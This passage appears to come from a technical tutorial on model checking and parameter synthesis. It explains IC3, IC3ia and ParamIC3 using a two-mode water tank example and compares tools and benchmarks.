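After adding a frame, IC3 propagates clauses forward. For each clause c in each frame Fᵢ, it uses the query Fᵢ ∧ T ∧ ¬c′ to check whether c still holds one step later. If the query is unsatisfiable, IC3 also adds c to Fᵢ₊₁.

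The search stops when two neighbouring frames Fᵢ and Fᵢ₊₁ are equal. Every step from Fᵢ leads into Fᵢ₊₁, so no step can then leave Fᵢ. Together with the other frame conditions, this makes Fᵢ an inductive invariant.

### IC3 on the two-mode tank

F₀ is "fill mode and 4 ≤ x < 6". One step from there leads to levels between 7 and 9, so IC3 adds F₁, which begins as 1 ≤ x ≤ 9. A possible run continues like this:

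| Query | Solver's answer | What IC3 does |
|---|---|---|
| Can F₁ step to an unsafe level? | yes, fill at 8 goes to 11 | tries to block "fill and x > 6" |
| Can F₀ step into that set? | no | adds "fill implies x < 6" to F₁ |
| Can F₁ step to an unsafe level? | yes, drain at 2 goes to 0 | tries to block "drain and x < 3" |
| Can F₀ step into that set? | no, and not into "x < 3" either | adds "x ≥ 3" to F₁ |
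| Can F₁ step to an unsafe level? | no | adds F₂ and copies "fill implies x < 6" into it |
| Can F₂ step to an unsafe level? | yes, drain at 2 goes to 0 | tries to block "drain and x < 3" |
| Can F₁ step into that set? | no | adds "drain implies x ≥ 3" to F₂ |
| Can F₂ step to an unsafe level? | no | adds F₃ and copies both clauses into it |

Now F₂ and F₃ agree, and IC3 stops with the invariant

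1 ≤ x ≤ 9, fill implies x < 6, and drain implies x ≥ 3.

This is easy to check by hand. From fill mode with 1 ≤ x < 6, the next level is at least 4 and below 9. From drain mode with 3 ≤ x ≤ 9, it is between 1 and 7. The switching rules guarantee the other two clauses after every step.

In the second row, IC3 can't drop "fill" from the blocked set, because the tank goes above 6 on its first step. It can't drop "x > 6" either, because the initial states are in fill mode. But it can loosen "x > 6" to "x ≥ 6", which gives the clause in the table. The clause "x ≥ 3" in the fourth row generalises too far. It is true at the start and after one step, but the tank later reaches level 2 in fill mode. Draining from 4 leads to 2, so the clause fails the propagation check. It therefore stays in frame F₁, where it is harmless, and IC3 learns the weaker clause for F₂.

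### From one predecessor to a set of them

In the first row, the solver finds a single state, with fill level 8, but IC3 blocks every state with a fill level above 6. IC3 has to block more than the one state because fill levels are real numbers. If it blocked only level 8, then 8.1, 8.01 and infinitely many other levels would remain, and the search might never end.

Quantifier elimination gives the exact set. The states in F₁ that can step to an unsafe level are those for which "there is a next state that T allows and P forbids". Eliminating the next state leaves

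(fill and x > 6) or (drain and x < 3).

If rain and leaks can change the level by up to 0.5, the elimination also has to remove the disturbance d, and the bounds become 5.5 and 3.5. IC3 needs predecessors repeatedly, so the time spent on elimination adds up. One version of IC3 therefore uses an *under-approximation*, which finds only some of the predecessors. It could keep only the case that the solver's state belongs to, which here is "fill and x > 6". Later queries will find the omitted states if they matter. However, every state in the set must be able to reach s, or a chain back to the start might not be a real run. Griggio warns that even the under-approximation can take a lot of computation and isn't available for every kind of formula.

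For some models, a technique called *lifting* is enough and needs less computation. *Dead-Code Detection with IC3 using SMT-LIBv2 Solvers* (Mentel, Seufert et al.) describes it for systems in which the state and the input determine the next state. In the state "fill at level 8", for example, the level can be written as two conditions, x ≥ 8 and x ≤ 8. Together with "fill", these contradict the claim that the next level is safe. The solver can report which conditions it needed for the contradiction. Here it didn't need x ≤ 8, so IC3 drops that condition and gets the set "fill and x ≥ 8".

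Splitting an equation such as "x = 8" into two bounds is useful because IC3 can then drop one bound and keep the other. Mentel and colleagues tested this on 8,778 questions about whether a line of automotive code can ever run. With the solver Bitwuzla and a one-hour limit, their basic version of IC3 proved 444 lines unreachable with equations and 761 with split bounds. Lifting can produce false counterexamples if the model contains states with no next state, which is another reason not to put the safety limits in the step formula.

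### Implicit predicate abstraction

*Infinite-state invariant checking with IC3 and predicate abstraction* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2016) presents IC3ia, a version of IC3 that avoids quantifier elimination. IC3ia describes states only by whether certain conditions, called *predicates*, are true. The first predicates come from the formulas for the initial states and the safety property. For the two-mode tank they are "fill", x ≥ 4, x < 6, x ≥ 1 and x ≤ 9, which divide the safe levels into three bands: 1 to 4, 4 to 6 and 6 to 9.

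Suppose the solver returns the state drain with x = 2, which leads to a violation. IC3ia substitutes these values into each predicate and gets the set "drain and 1 ≤ x < 4" without quantifier elimination.

But the band also contains drain at 3.5, from which the next level is 1.5 and safe. IC3ia may therefore find a chain of bands that matches no real run:

fill 4 to 6 → drain 6 to 9 → drain 4 to 6 → drain 1 to 4 → below 1.

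Although each arrow is possible from some level in its band, the tank can't follow the whole chain, because it enters the fourth band at a level above 3 (otherwise it would have switched to fill mode) and would have to leave that band from a level below 3.

The abstraction is *implicit* because IC3ia never computes a table of which band can lead to which. Its queries use real steps, but the state where one step ends may differ from the state where the next begins, as long as the two agree on every predicate. In the chain above, the third step may end at 3.5 and the fourth begin at 2. According to Cimatti and colleagues, computing the table in advance often becomes impractical with a few dozen predicates, while IC3ia solved problems with as many as 800.

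When IC3ia finds a chain, it uses the solver to check whether a real run passes through the same bands. If none does, it rules out the chain with a new predicate taken from an *interpolant*, a formula that follows from the first part of the chain, contradicts the rest and mentions only the state where the two parts meet. Here, x ≥ 3 is an interpolant because the first three steps imply it, and the level can't fall below 1 in the last step if it holds. Adding x ≥ 3 as a sixth predicate splits the lowest band in two and removes the false chain. IC3ia keeps all the clauses it has learned and continues. In the finer abstraction, the tank can only reach fill levels from 1 to 6 and drain levels from 3 to 9, which is the invariant that the earlier run found.

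Cimatti and colleagues also give an example that simpler methods cannot prove. Two integers c and d start at 0, and each step adds d to c and then 1 to d. The property is "d ≤ 3 or c > d". It holds because c is 6 when d reaches 4 and stays greater than d from then on. k-induction fails for every k, because d can start far below zero in the assumed run. A version of IC3 that blocks single states never finishes. IC3ia proves the property after adding predicates four times. In its invariant, c is 0 while d is 0 or 1, at least 1 when d is 2, at least 3 when d is 3, and greater than d after that.

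### Which method suits which problem

Kindermann and colleagues compared k-induction with IC3 on a model of an emergency diesel generator for a nuclear power plant. The model has 24 clocks and 130 other state variables. Seven of its 15 properties hold, and both methods proved each of those in less than a second. k-induction refuted each of the eight false properties in under three seconds, but IC3 reached the one-hour limit on four of them. On a smaller part of the model, with 7 clocks, IC3 refuted the same four properties in about 0.3 seconds each.

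These properties were mostly too easy to separate the methods, so the researchers generated 10,000 random ones for each of the two models. IC3 was clearly better on the properties that hold, and k-induction was clearly better on those that don't. k-induction is fast on properties that don't hold because its base case is bounded model checking. IC3 searches backwards from the violation and follows one chain of states at a time, which the researchers think is why it finds counterexamples slowly. On a standard test, a protocol that lets only one process at a time use a shared resource, k-induction ran out of time with three processes, while IC3 handled more.

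Kindermann and colleagues recommend running IC3 and bounded model checking in parallel. Their versions rely on all clocks advancing at the same rate, so their timings are weak evidence of how fast the methods would run on tanks or carts. Using bounded model checking to find violations and IC3 to prove safety should carry over better, because it follows from how the two searches work. Bounded model checking is the better first choice when a designer suspects a setting is unsafe, and IC3 is better once many steps have been checked without finding a violation. ParamIC3 builds on IC3 to find whole regions of safe parameters, and k-induction is also used with neural policies.

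The evidence favours implicit abstraction (IC3ia) over other versions of IC3. On 99 problems in linear real arithmetic, with a limit of 20 minutes each, IC3ia solved seven more than the older version with under-approximated quantifier elimination and took less time in total. The older version also needed careful tuning, and seemingly similar configurations did much worse. The developers of both versions ran this comparison, but an independent team's implementation of IC3ia performed nearly as well as theirs on a separate set of integer problems.

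With good starting predicates, IC3ia often doesn't need to add more. On 110 small C programs, it always had to add predicates when it started with only the default ones, but it solved 72 without adding any when a separate analysis of the program supplied more. A controller's switching levels are obvious candidates for starting predicates. If the engineer had supplied x ≤ 3 for the two-mode tank, IC3ia would never have found the false chain.

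### Tools

- **nuXmv**, a model checker from the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler, offers bounded model checking, k-induction and IC3 with implicit abstraction for models with integers and reals, according to the 2023 survey by Cimatti and colleagues.
- **Kind 2** checks programs in Lustre, a language for control software. In the version that Cimatti and colleagues tested in 2016, it could run all three methods in parallel, along with two processes that look for invariants, and share what each one discovered.
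- **ic3ia** is an open-source program of about 1,700 lines that Griggio published for teaching. It runs on the solver MathSAT and reads models in a simple extension of the SMT-LIB format.
- **Z3**, the solver that Neider and Markgraf used, has its own version of IC3. Spacer and Golem are related tools, which take the conditions for an invariant as implications with an unknown formula and search for that formula.

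An engineer can also write IC3 on top of an ordinary SMT solver, as Mentel and colleagues did. Their program used a solver to recheck every invariant it found. The choice of solver matters a lot. With the same options, the program proved 1,007 lines of code unreachable with either Bitwuzla or MathSAT, but only 834 with Z3 and 832 with cvc5. Those problems involve floating-point numbers, which are rounded, so the ranking may differ for linear real arithmetic.

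Mentel and colleagues did not compare their program with nuXmv, Spacer or Golem because, as far as they knew, none of these handles floating-point numbers directly. Modelling floating-point numbers as real numbers can change the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10²⁰ + 1 equals 10²⁰, so a condition that tests whether the two are equal is true on the computer and false over the reals. A proof over the reals therefore covers the controller's formula, but not the rounding errors of the processor that runs it.

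## Computing the exact region by removing unsafe settings

IC3 proves or refutes one setting at a time. To get a region from it, an engineer can leave the threshold p open for the solver to choose and add p′ = p to the step formula so that the value stays constant. If IC3 proves the property for this model, every threshold is safe. Otherwise, it returns a counterexample with an unsafe value of p. The engineer excludes that value and runs IC3 again, repeating this until a proof succeeds. The remaining thresholds form the exact region.

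This works if p has finitely many possible values. If the tank's threshold had to be a whole number from 0 to 10, seven rounds would remove 0, 1, 2, 7, 8, 9 and 10. It fails over the real numbers because the first counterexample might have p = 7.5, and excluding 7.5 still leaves 7.4, 7.49 and infinitely many other unsafe thresholds. Mover concludes in *Verification of Hybrid Systems using Satisfiability Modulo Theories* that each counterexample has to remove a whole set of settings.

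### Removing all settings that fail along one path

An earlier method did this for scheduling problems, in which several tasks share a processor and each has a deadline. *Symbolic Computation of Schedulability Regions using parametric timed automata* (Cimatti and Ramadian, 2008) computes the region of parameters for which a feasible schedule exists. Its models are state machines with clocks, with some of the timing constants left as parameters.

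The method finds a path to a failure and encodes the whole path as a formula, with a separate copy of the state variables for each step, as in bounded model checking. It then eliminates all the state variables, leaving a condition on the parameters alone. Every setting that satisfies this condition fails along a path of the same kind, so the method removes all of them and looks for another path. Cimatti and Ramadian proved that their algorithm terminates for periodic tasks with bounded offsets.

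The method has two weaknesses. Quantifier elimination gets harder as the path gets longer, because every step adds another copy of the state variables. The search for the next path also starts from scratch, although most of what the solver derived about the system is still true.

### ParamIC3 step by step

ParamIC3, an extension of IC3, addresses both problems. Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues introduced it in *Parameter Synthesis with IC3* (2013), and Mover, one of its four developers, gives the algorithm and its proof in full.

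The frames and the sets that IC3 tries to block now describe combinations of a state and a setting. For the tank, these are pairs (x, p). The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with an empty set β of removed settings, and let the first frame F₀ be the start formula.
2. Look for pairs in the last frame that can reach an unsafe state in one step. Try to block them, and their predecessors in earlier frames, as in ordinary IC3.
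3. If the chain of predecessors gets back to F₀, it is a counterexample s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, in which s₀ contains only initial states and sₙ only unsafe ones. Ordinary IC3 would stop here. ParamIC3 instead projects the first set onto the parameters, by eliminating x from "there is an x such that s₀(x, p)". The result is a set b(p) of unsafe settings.
4. Add b to β. Add "not b" as a conjunct to the start formula, the step formula and F₀.
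5. If the start formula is now unsatisfiable, stop and report that no setting is safe. Otherwise go back to step 2 with all frames and clauses intact, and try again to block s₁.
6. When the last frame has no pairs left that can reach an unsafe state, add a new frame and propagate clauses forward. If two neighbouring frames are equal, stop and return every setting outside β. If not, go back to step 2.

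Only steps 3 to 5 differ from ordinary IC3. Adding "not b" to the step formula is valid because parameters never change during a run, so a run that starts with a setting that has not been removed keeps that setting.

### The tank, worked through

F₀ is 4 ≤ x ≤ 6, with no restriction on p. One step from there leads to a level between 2 and 4 or between 7 and 9. All of these levels are safe, so IC3 adds F₁, which begins as 1 ≤ x ≤ 9.

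**First removal.** A pair in F₁ can drain below 1 if p ≤ x < 3. ParamIC3 looks for initial states that lead into this set. The tank must drain to get there, so the new level x − 2 has to be at least p and below 3. The first set of the counterexample is therefore

s₀: 4 ≤ x < 5 ∧ x ≥ p + 2.

From any of these pairs, the tank drains twice and ends up below 1. With p = 2, for example, the level can go from 4.5 to 2.5 to 0.5. Eliminating x means requiring each of its lower bounds, 4 and p + 2, to be less than its upper bound, 5. The first condition, 4 < 5, is always true, and the second, p + 2 < 5, simplifies to p < 3, so ParamIC3 removes p < 3.

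**Second removal.** A pair in F₁ can overflow if 6 < x < p. An initial state leads into this set if the pump runs and the new level, x + 3, is still below p:

s₀: 4 ≤ x ≤ 6 ∧ x < p − 3.

Here the lower bound is 4 and the upper bounds are 6 and p − 3. Pairing the lower bound with each upper bound gives 4 ≤ 6, which always holds, and 4 < p − 3, so ParamIC3 removes p > 7. An example of such a run with p = 8 is 4.5, 7.5, 10.5.

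The remaining thresholds are 3 ≤ p ≤ 7, and ParamIC3 tries again to block the set 6 < x < p. It now succeeds, because the pump raises the level from an initial state to at least 7, and p is at most 7. It adds the clause "x ≤ 6 or x ≥ p" to F₁. No pair in F₁ can now reach an unsafe level, so ParamIC3 adds F₂, which also begins as 1 ≤ x ≤ 9. The clause in F₁ fails the propagation check, because with p = 7 the drain lowers the level from 8.5 to 6.5.

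**Third removal.** In F₂, the pairs with 6 < x < p can still overflow. One way to get there from F₁ is to drain from a level above 8, provided that x ≥ p and x − 2 < p. An initial state reaches that set by pumping, if x is above 5:

s₀: 5 < x ≤ 6 ∧ x < p − 1 ∧ x ≥ p − 3.

The tank then pumps, drains, pumps again and overflows. With p = 7 and a start at 5.5, this is the run 5.5, 8.5, 6.5, 9.5 from the first section. The lower bounds on x are 5 and p − 3, and the upper bounds are 6 and p − 1. Comparing each lower bound with each upper bound gives four conditions. Two of them, 5 < 6 and p − 3 < p − 1, are always true. The other two, 5 < p − 1 and p − 3 ≤ 6, give 6 < p ≤ 9. ParamIC3 had already removed the thresholds above 7, and removing some of them again doesn't change the result.

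That leaves 3 ≤ p ≤ 6. For these thresholds, the clause "x ≤ 6 or x ≥ p" is always true, since any level above 6 is also above p. The clause now passes the propagation check and moves into F₂. This makes F₁ and F₂ equal, so the algorithm stops.

The clause no longer restricts anything, so the invariant is 1 ≤ x ≤ 9, the winning set already used to prove these thresholds safe.

The solver could have found the overflow before the underflow, or found different paths, but the final region would be the same.

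With more than one parameter, each removal cuts a shape out of a higher-dimensional space. Suppose the pump raises the level by an open amount q instead of 3. The tank overflows on its first step if

4 ≤ x ≤ 6 ∧ x < p ∧ x + q > 9.

The lower bounds on x are 4 and 9 − q, and the upper bounds are 6 and p. Eliminating x leaves p > 4 ∧ q > 3 ∧ p + q > 9. This area of the (p, q) plane is unbounded and has a slanted edge, and a single counterexample removes all of it.

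### Why the result is exact

The proof has to show that ParamIC3 removes only unsafe settings and keeps only safe ones.

For the first part, take any setting in b. By the definition of b, some initial state pairs with this setting in s₀. IC3 builds its chain backwards so that every pair in one set can step to some pair in the next. A real run therefore leads from this initial state to an unsafe one. The setting stays the same along the run, so the setting is unsafe.

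IC3 doesn't have to find all the predecessors at each stage. If it misses some, the set b is smaller than it could be, but it still contains only unsafe settings. But overestimating the predecessors could make ParamIC3 remove a safe setting.

The second part depends on the learned clauses. IC3 found them for a model with more settings, and ParamIC3 goes on using them after each removal. The four conditions on frames show why this is valid:

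- F₀ must describe the initial states. ParamIC3 adds the same conjunct to both, so they still agree.
- Each frame must imply the next. F₀ has become stronger, so it still implies F₁, and the later frames have not changed.
- A step from one frame must lead into the next. The new step formula allows only steps that the old one allowed, so no step can newly leave a frame.
- Every frame must imply the safety property. None of them has become weaker.

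Each clause is justified by a query that the solver found unsatisfiable, and adding a conjunct can't make such a query satisfiable. When two neighbouring frames are equal, IC3 has therefore proved the property for the current model, which contains exactly the settings that ParamIC3 did not remove. These settings are all safe and every removed setting is unsafe, so the region is exact.

All of this assumes that the run ends, which the next section takes up.

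A setting for which the model has no initial states counts as safe, because it can't violate anything. If the start formula for the tank includes the bounds 0 ≤ p ≤ 10, every counterexample satisfies them too, so ParamIC3 removes only unsafe thresholds between 0 and 10. It then returns "p < 0, or 3 ≤ p ≤ 6, or p > 10", and the engineer has to intersect this with the bounds to get the useful range, 3 ≤ p ≤ 6.

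### How much of a counterexample to project

Projecting only s₀ eliminates fewer variables than projecting the whole path. For a system with four state variables and a ten-step counterexample, it eliminates 4 variables instead of 44, because the path has 11 states, each with its own copy of the four variables.

The drawback is that s₀ may be a small set. In the tank run above, IC3 found all the predecessors along each path, so projecting s₀ removed as much as projecting the whole path would have. With an under-approximation, projecting s₀ can remove much less. Suppose IC3 keeps the starting level from the solver's answer, say 4.2, instead of working out a range. The first set is then x = 4.2 ∧ p ≤ 2.2, and ParamIC3 removes p ≤ 2.2. The next two answers might start at 4.6 and 4.8, so ParamIC3 would remove p ≤ 2.6 and then p ≤ 2.8. The removals can continue forever, approaching p = 3 without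 reaching it. Projecting the whole path, with its two drain steps and the starting level left open, removes everything below 3 at once.

Mover describes an even more general choice, projecting all paths of a given length together. For the tank, one elimination over all two-step paths gives "p < 3 or p > 7", and one over all three-step paths gives "p ≤ 2 or p > 6". But the formula then contains every combination of pump and drain, eight for three steps and 1,024 for ten. Between these extremes, an algorithm could project only the part of a path up to some intermediate set sᵢ.

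ParamIC3 first projects only s₀, which takes less computation than projecting the whole path. If it removes too many regions one after another, it also projects the whole path, with the Boolean variables fixed to their values in the counterexample. It stops this second projection if it exceeds a limit on elementary operations. Stopping is safe because the set computed from s₀ is already correct to remove.

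### How well it performed

The developers tested ParamIC3 on 92 problems from 13 families, taken from earlier work on parameter synthesis for hybrid systems. Each problem had a limit of 600 seconds and 3 GB of memory. For two of the three comparisons, they translated the problems into transition systems in two ways. Mover gives the total as 192, although twice 92 is 184.

| Compared with | Result for ParamIC3 |
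|---|---|
| the path-based method of 2008 | 5 more problems solved, and almost always faster |
| ParamIC3 projecting only s₀ | 6 more problems solved, with no slowdown on the others |
| RED, a specialised tool for timed and linear hybrid automata | faster on more problems than it was slower, but no clear winner |

The first comparison is reasonably fair to the older method because the developers rebuilt that method on the same version of IC3 that ParamIC3 uses. They did this because its original program used bounded model checking and decided when to stop by using knowledge about scheduling that is not available for systems in general.

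A gain of five problems out of 192 is small, so speed is the stronger result. By these counts, the version that projects only s₀ solved one problem fewer than the path-based method, so keeping the clauses and shortening the elimination would not have produced this gain without the heuristic.

RED computes the set of all reachable states and derives the parameters from it, as do the older tools HyTech and TReX. ParamIC3 does not compute this set, which can save a lot of work. If the tank's threshold has no upper limit, a plain step-by-step computation of the reachable pairs never finishes, because for any number n some threshold is high enough for the pump to run n times in a row. ParamIC3 removed all of those thresholds with one two-step counterexample.

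Most of the test problems came from RED's own collection, which should favour RED, but for this comparison the developers used whichever translation suited ParamIC3 best. Each tool solved some problems much faster than the other, and Mover calls the two somewhat complementary.

These benchmarks are linear hybrid systems, and none is a learned controller. A linear hybrid system switches between modes, and within each mode linear constraints limit how fast its quantities change. A controller with a few thresholds, like the tank's, is close to this class. The results don't show how long ParamIC3 would take on a decision tree with hundreds of open split points or on a network with open biases.

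Several other tools solve related but different problems, so their results are not directly comparable. According to Mover, IMITATOR starts from one setting and finds the others that produce the same sequences of discrete steps. If the controller is known to be safe at the starting setting, this yields a safe region around that setting, but in general not the largest one. Frehse and colleagues' method for linear hybrid automata removes unsafe regions in a similar way to the path-based method, but returns only part of the safe region.

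### What has followed

The most direct extension adds costs, such as power use or weight, because safe settings are rarely equally good. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Parameter Synthesis for Monotonic Cost Functions* (Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues, 2014) gives algorithms for finding safe settings on the *Pareto front*, meaning that no other safe setting is better on one cost without being worse on another. The algorithms, also based on IC3, alternate between looking for safe settings and lowering the cost. The most effective one reuses inductive invariants from earlier rounds. Bittner and colleagues tested it on product-line engineering and diagnosability synthesis, again not on learned controllers.

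Bozzano et al. apply parameter synthesis to safety analysis. They ask which events can cause a system with redundant components and monitors to switch to another operating mode. They reduce this question to finding parameters for a temporal logic property, which can describe the order of events as well as single states.

ParamIC3 used the older version of IC3, which relies on quantifier elimination. The same four researchers published IC3ia a year later, but switching to it would not remove quantifier elimination entirely, because projecting s₀ onto the parameters is itself quantifier elimination.

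### Tools that offer it

The developers implemented ParamIC3 in nuXmv, with MathSAT as the solver. Engineers can also use it through HyCOMP, a model checker for hybrid systems that the same group built on nuXmv. In *HYCOMP*, Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues explain that the engineer declares each parameter with the keyword FROZENVAR, which marks a variable that never changes, and writes the safety property as an invariant. The tool returns a formula over the parameters that describes the safe region. This region need not be convex, so a setting halfway between two safe ones may be unsafe. FBK's *HyCOMP* page still lists parameter synthesis among the main features, and the program is free for non-commercial use.

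HyCOMP converts continuous-time models into steps. It also accepts purely discrete models, such as the tank with its fixed steps, and skips the conversion for those.

The conversion can create nonlinear terms from a parameter that looks harmless in the original model. In an example from Cimatti and colleagues, water flows into a tank at a rate of at most *maxin*. In the converted model, the inflow during one step is at most delta · *maxin*, where delta is the time that passes. This is linear because *maxin* is a fixed number. If *maxin* were a parameter, the formula would multiply two unknowns, which ParamIC3's implementation can't handle because it supports only linear arithmetic. Thresholds and time limits can be parameters without causing this problem.

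## What to do when the search does not finish

Cimatti and colleagues promise the exact region only if ParamIC3 terminates. It may not terminate even for a model with one state variable, one parameter and only linear formulas.

### A run that goes on for ever

Suppose the inflow and outflow of a tank almost cancel, so that the level gains a small net amount p at every step. Let x be the deviation from the normal level, which must never rise above 10:

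- start: x = 0
- step: x′ = x + p
- safety: x ≤ 10

After n steps, x equals n·p, so x never rises above 0 if p is zero or negative, but eventually passes 10 if p is positive, however small. The exact region is therefore p ≤ 0.

A counterexample of n steps needs n·p > 10, so it removes only the settings with p > 10/n. For example, a ten-step counterexample removes every setting above 1, and a hundred-step counterexample removes every setting above 0.1. After any finite number of removals, if the longest counterexample so far has N steps, the unsafe settings with 0 < p ≤ 10/N remain. ParamIC3 stops only when it has proved every remaining setting safe, so it never stops.

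Projecting the whole path fixed the slow removals near p = 3 in the previous section, but it doesn't help here because p = 0.01 cannot cause a violation in fewer than 1,001 steps. Restricting p to multiples of 0.01 makes the number of removals finite, though the solver still has to search 1,001 steps deep.

A better algorithm could detect the pattern in this example, but one that always finishes is unlikely to exist. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* proves that a related task, constructing one program that is correct for every parameter value, is undecidable even if the task is decidable for each individual value.

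### What an interrupted run leaves behind

If the engineer stops the run after the hundred-step counterexample, p ≤ 0.1 remains. This is an *outer approximation* of the exact region, which means it contains every safe setting but may also contain unsafe ones. It is not safe to use as the final region because with p = 0.05, for example, the tank would work normally for 200 steps and break the limit on step 201.

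The outer approximation is still useful, because every setting outside it is unsafe, and if it is empty, no safe setting exists. Once IC3 has built the frame Fₖ, all the remaining settings are also safe for at least the first k steps. That may be enough for a controller that performs a 50-step task and then restarts, provided the restart returns the system to an initial state.

For unlimited runs, the engineer needs an *inner approximation*, which is a safe region that may leave out some safe settings. Removing unsafe settings can't produce one until all of them are gone, so the engineer has to prove settings safe instead. This is easy in the drift example. For every p ≤ 0, adding p to x doesn't increase x, so x ≤ 10 is an inductive invariant.

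### Proving one box at a time

A *box* gives each parameter an interval. The engineer picks a box from the remaining settings, adds its bounds to the model and runs an ordinary invariant check, such as IC3 with p′ = p. If the check succeeds, the engineer adds the whole box to the inner approximation. If it fails, the engineer splits the box and checks each part, repeating this down to some minimum size.

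Suppose only drifts from −1 to 1 matter, so that the interrupted run leaves −1 ≤ p ≤ 0.1. This box fails, and halving it gives −1 to −0.45, which passes, and −0.45 to 0.1, which fails. Two more cuts, at −0.175 and −0.0375, extend the proven part to −1 ≤ p ≤ −0.0375, or 96% of the safe drifts in the range. A single cut at 0 would prove all of them, but halving never lands exactly on 0, so it always leaves some unproven.

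Each check needs a time limit, and a timeout should count as a failure. IC3 has to find a run of at least 101 steps to refute the box from −0.0375 to 0.1, and boxes with smaller positive drifts take longer.

*A Python-Based Tool Using Parameter Synthesis to Find Safe and Unsafe Regions* (Wiegel, 2021) describes a tool that automates the splitting for formulas whose free variables are all parameters. The tool uses the solver Z3 to check whether the formula can be true anywhere in a box, and whether its negation can. The box is safe if the negation can't be true and unsafe if the formula can't be. If both can be true, the tool splits the box, by default in the middle of every dimension. For constraints that compare one parameter with a number, it can also cut next to that number before the search begins. Wiegel says the tool can classify about 90% of a region in seconds. He also tried to find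 better cutting points by sampling, but disabled that feature because he couldn't get an efficient version without bugs.

Whether a box is safe for a closed loop depends on runs of any length, so the question is not a single formula about the parameters. The invariant check replaces the first of Wiegel's two queries, which tests whether a box is safe. The sets that ParamIC3 has already removed can replace the second, which tests whether a box is unsafe, because any box inside those sets is unsafe.

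With two parameters, boxes fit the border between safe and unsafe settings less well. An example is the tank whose pump raises the level by an open amount q, with 3 ≤ p ≤ 6 and 0 ≤ q ≤ 6. Every setting in this box with p + q ≤ 9 is safe, as an earlier section showed. The rest are unsafe, because the level can get arbitrarily close to p from below, and the pump then raises it past 9. The border is the slanted line p + q = 9, and the safe part is three quarters of the box.

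| Rounds of halving both sides | Share of the safe part proven | Boxes the line cuts through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 2 |
| 2 | 83% | 4 |
| 3 | 92% | 8 |

With two parameters, each round halves the unproven part but doubles the number of boxes on the border. With three parameters the border is a surface, so the number of boxes grows about fourfold per round, and with ten parameters about 512-fold.

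Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter synthesis for Markov models*, stop the search once boxes that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe cover a percentage of the parameter space chosen in advance, such as 95%. Their models move between states at random, with some of the probabilities left as parameters, and the property limits the probability of an event. The algorithm reaches the exact border between the safe and unsafe regions only in the limit, because the boxes there have to become infinitely small. The search is guaranteed to reach its target for Markov models, but not for closed loops in general, where a single box check may run for ever.

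Coverage can also mislead if the safe region is thin. Suppose the tank gains p₁ and loses p₂ at every step, and x must stay between −10 and 10. Only settings with p₁ = p₂ are safe. They form a line, so every box with some width in both directions contains unsafe settings. Box splitting can classify 99% of the space as unsafe and never find a safe setting.

### Searching for a setting and its proof together

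If regions take too long to compute, one safe setting may be enough. *SMT-Based CPS Parameter Synthesis* (Riener, Könighofer and colleagues, 2017) searches for a setting and an inductive invariant at the same time. The engineer supplies a *template*, which is an invariant with some numbers left open. For the tank with one threshold, the template could be a ≤ x ≤ b. The solver then searches for values of p, a and b that pass the start, step and safety checks for every level x.

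This question has the form "there are p, a and b such that for all x ...", which SMT solvers handle poorly. Riener and colleagues use *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, or CEGIS, to break it into simpler ones. One query finds values that pass the checks for a short list of levels. Another query looks for a level at which those values fail, and CEGIS adds this level to the list. On the tank, this might go as follows:

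| Candidate | Level at which it fails |
|---|---|
| p = 0, invariant 0 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 5, an initial level outside the invariant |
| p = 8, invariant 1 ≤ x ≤ 9 | 7, which the pump raises to 10 |
| p = 6.5, invariant 1 ≤ x ≤ 9 | 6.2, which the pump raises to 9.2 |
| p = 5, invariant 1 ≤ x ≤ 9 | none |

This loop can also run forever. Instead of p = 5, the solver might have tried 6.1, which fails at 6.05, then 6.03, which fails at 6.01, and so on towards 6. Riener and colleagues therefore replace parts of every second counterexample with random values, provided the result is still a counterexample. They also clear the list from time to time and start again. An optional rule restarts the search when successive candidates hardly differ.

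A template can be too simple to express any inductive invariant. In the two-mode tank, no interval of levels is closed under every step, because filling from the top of the interval always leads out of it. Riener and colleagues relax the step check by using *n-step inductive* invariants, which may fail temporarily if they hold again within n steps and every state in between is safe. For the two-mode tank, 3 ≤ x ≤ 6 works with n = 3. Filling from 6 takes the level to 9, and it then drains to 7 and 5. Draining from 3 takes it to 1, and filling brings it back to 4.

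The researchers tested their tool on two thermostats and two water tanks, each with a single real-valued quantity and two or four parameters. They averaged the results over 100 runs:

| Problem | Parameters | Result | Time for the last n tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| first thermostat | 2 | nothing at n = 1, found at n = 2 | 0.33 s |
| second thermostat | 4 | nothing at n = 1 or 2, found at n = 3 | 3.8 s |
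| safe water tank | 2 | found at n = 1 | 0.3 s |
| unsafe water tank | 2 | nothing at n = 1 or 2 | 0.34 s |

These times are from runs without the restart rule for similar candidates. For the unsafe tank, the rule cut the time at n = 1 from 118 to 14 seconds, but it made little difference elsewhere. The problems are tiny, and the researchers designed the randomising and the regular restarts to make these benchmarks terminate, so the times are weak evidence about larger controllers. A negative answer, such as "nothing at n = 1" for the thermostats, means that no setting has a proof of that form. Some settings may still be safe.

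We can extend a setting found this way to a region by keeping the invariant from the last row of the CEGIS run, 1 ≤ x ≤ 9, and making p a free variable again. Eliminating the levels from the step check then gives 3 ≤ p ≤ 6, which is the exact region in this example. In general, the result is an inner approximation, because some safe settings may need a different invariant.

With many parameters, current work tends to look for one setting instead of a region. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-enabled Parameter Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems from Signal Temporal Logic*, note that methods that find regions by propagating sets scale poorly with the number of parameters. They use gradient descent on simulated runs to find a promising setting, then compute the set of states the system can reach with that setting from all allowed initial states. Their examples have 6 to 18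 parameters and include a quadrotor with 12 state variables whose mass, size and control gains are all parameters. The resulting guarantee covers a fixed period, 5 seconds for the quadrotor. Training also often fails. On a gene network with 18 parameters, only one of 12 starting points led to a satisfactory setting, even after extra training.

### What each answer guarantees

For the drift example with −1 ≤ p ≤ 1, the answers compare as follows:

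| Answer | Example | A setting inside | A setting outside | Typical source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact region | −1 ≤ p ≤ 0 | safe | unsafe | ParamIC3, if it finishes |
| outer approximation | −1 ≤ p ≤ 0.1 | possibly unsafe | unsafe | ParamIC3, interrupted |
| inner approximation | −1 ≤ p ≤ −0.0375 | safe | unknown | box splitting, or one invariant for many settings |
| single setting | p = −0.5 | safe | unknown | a template and CEGIS |

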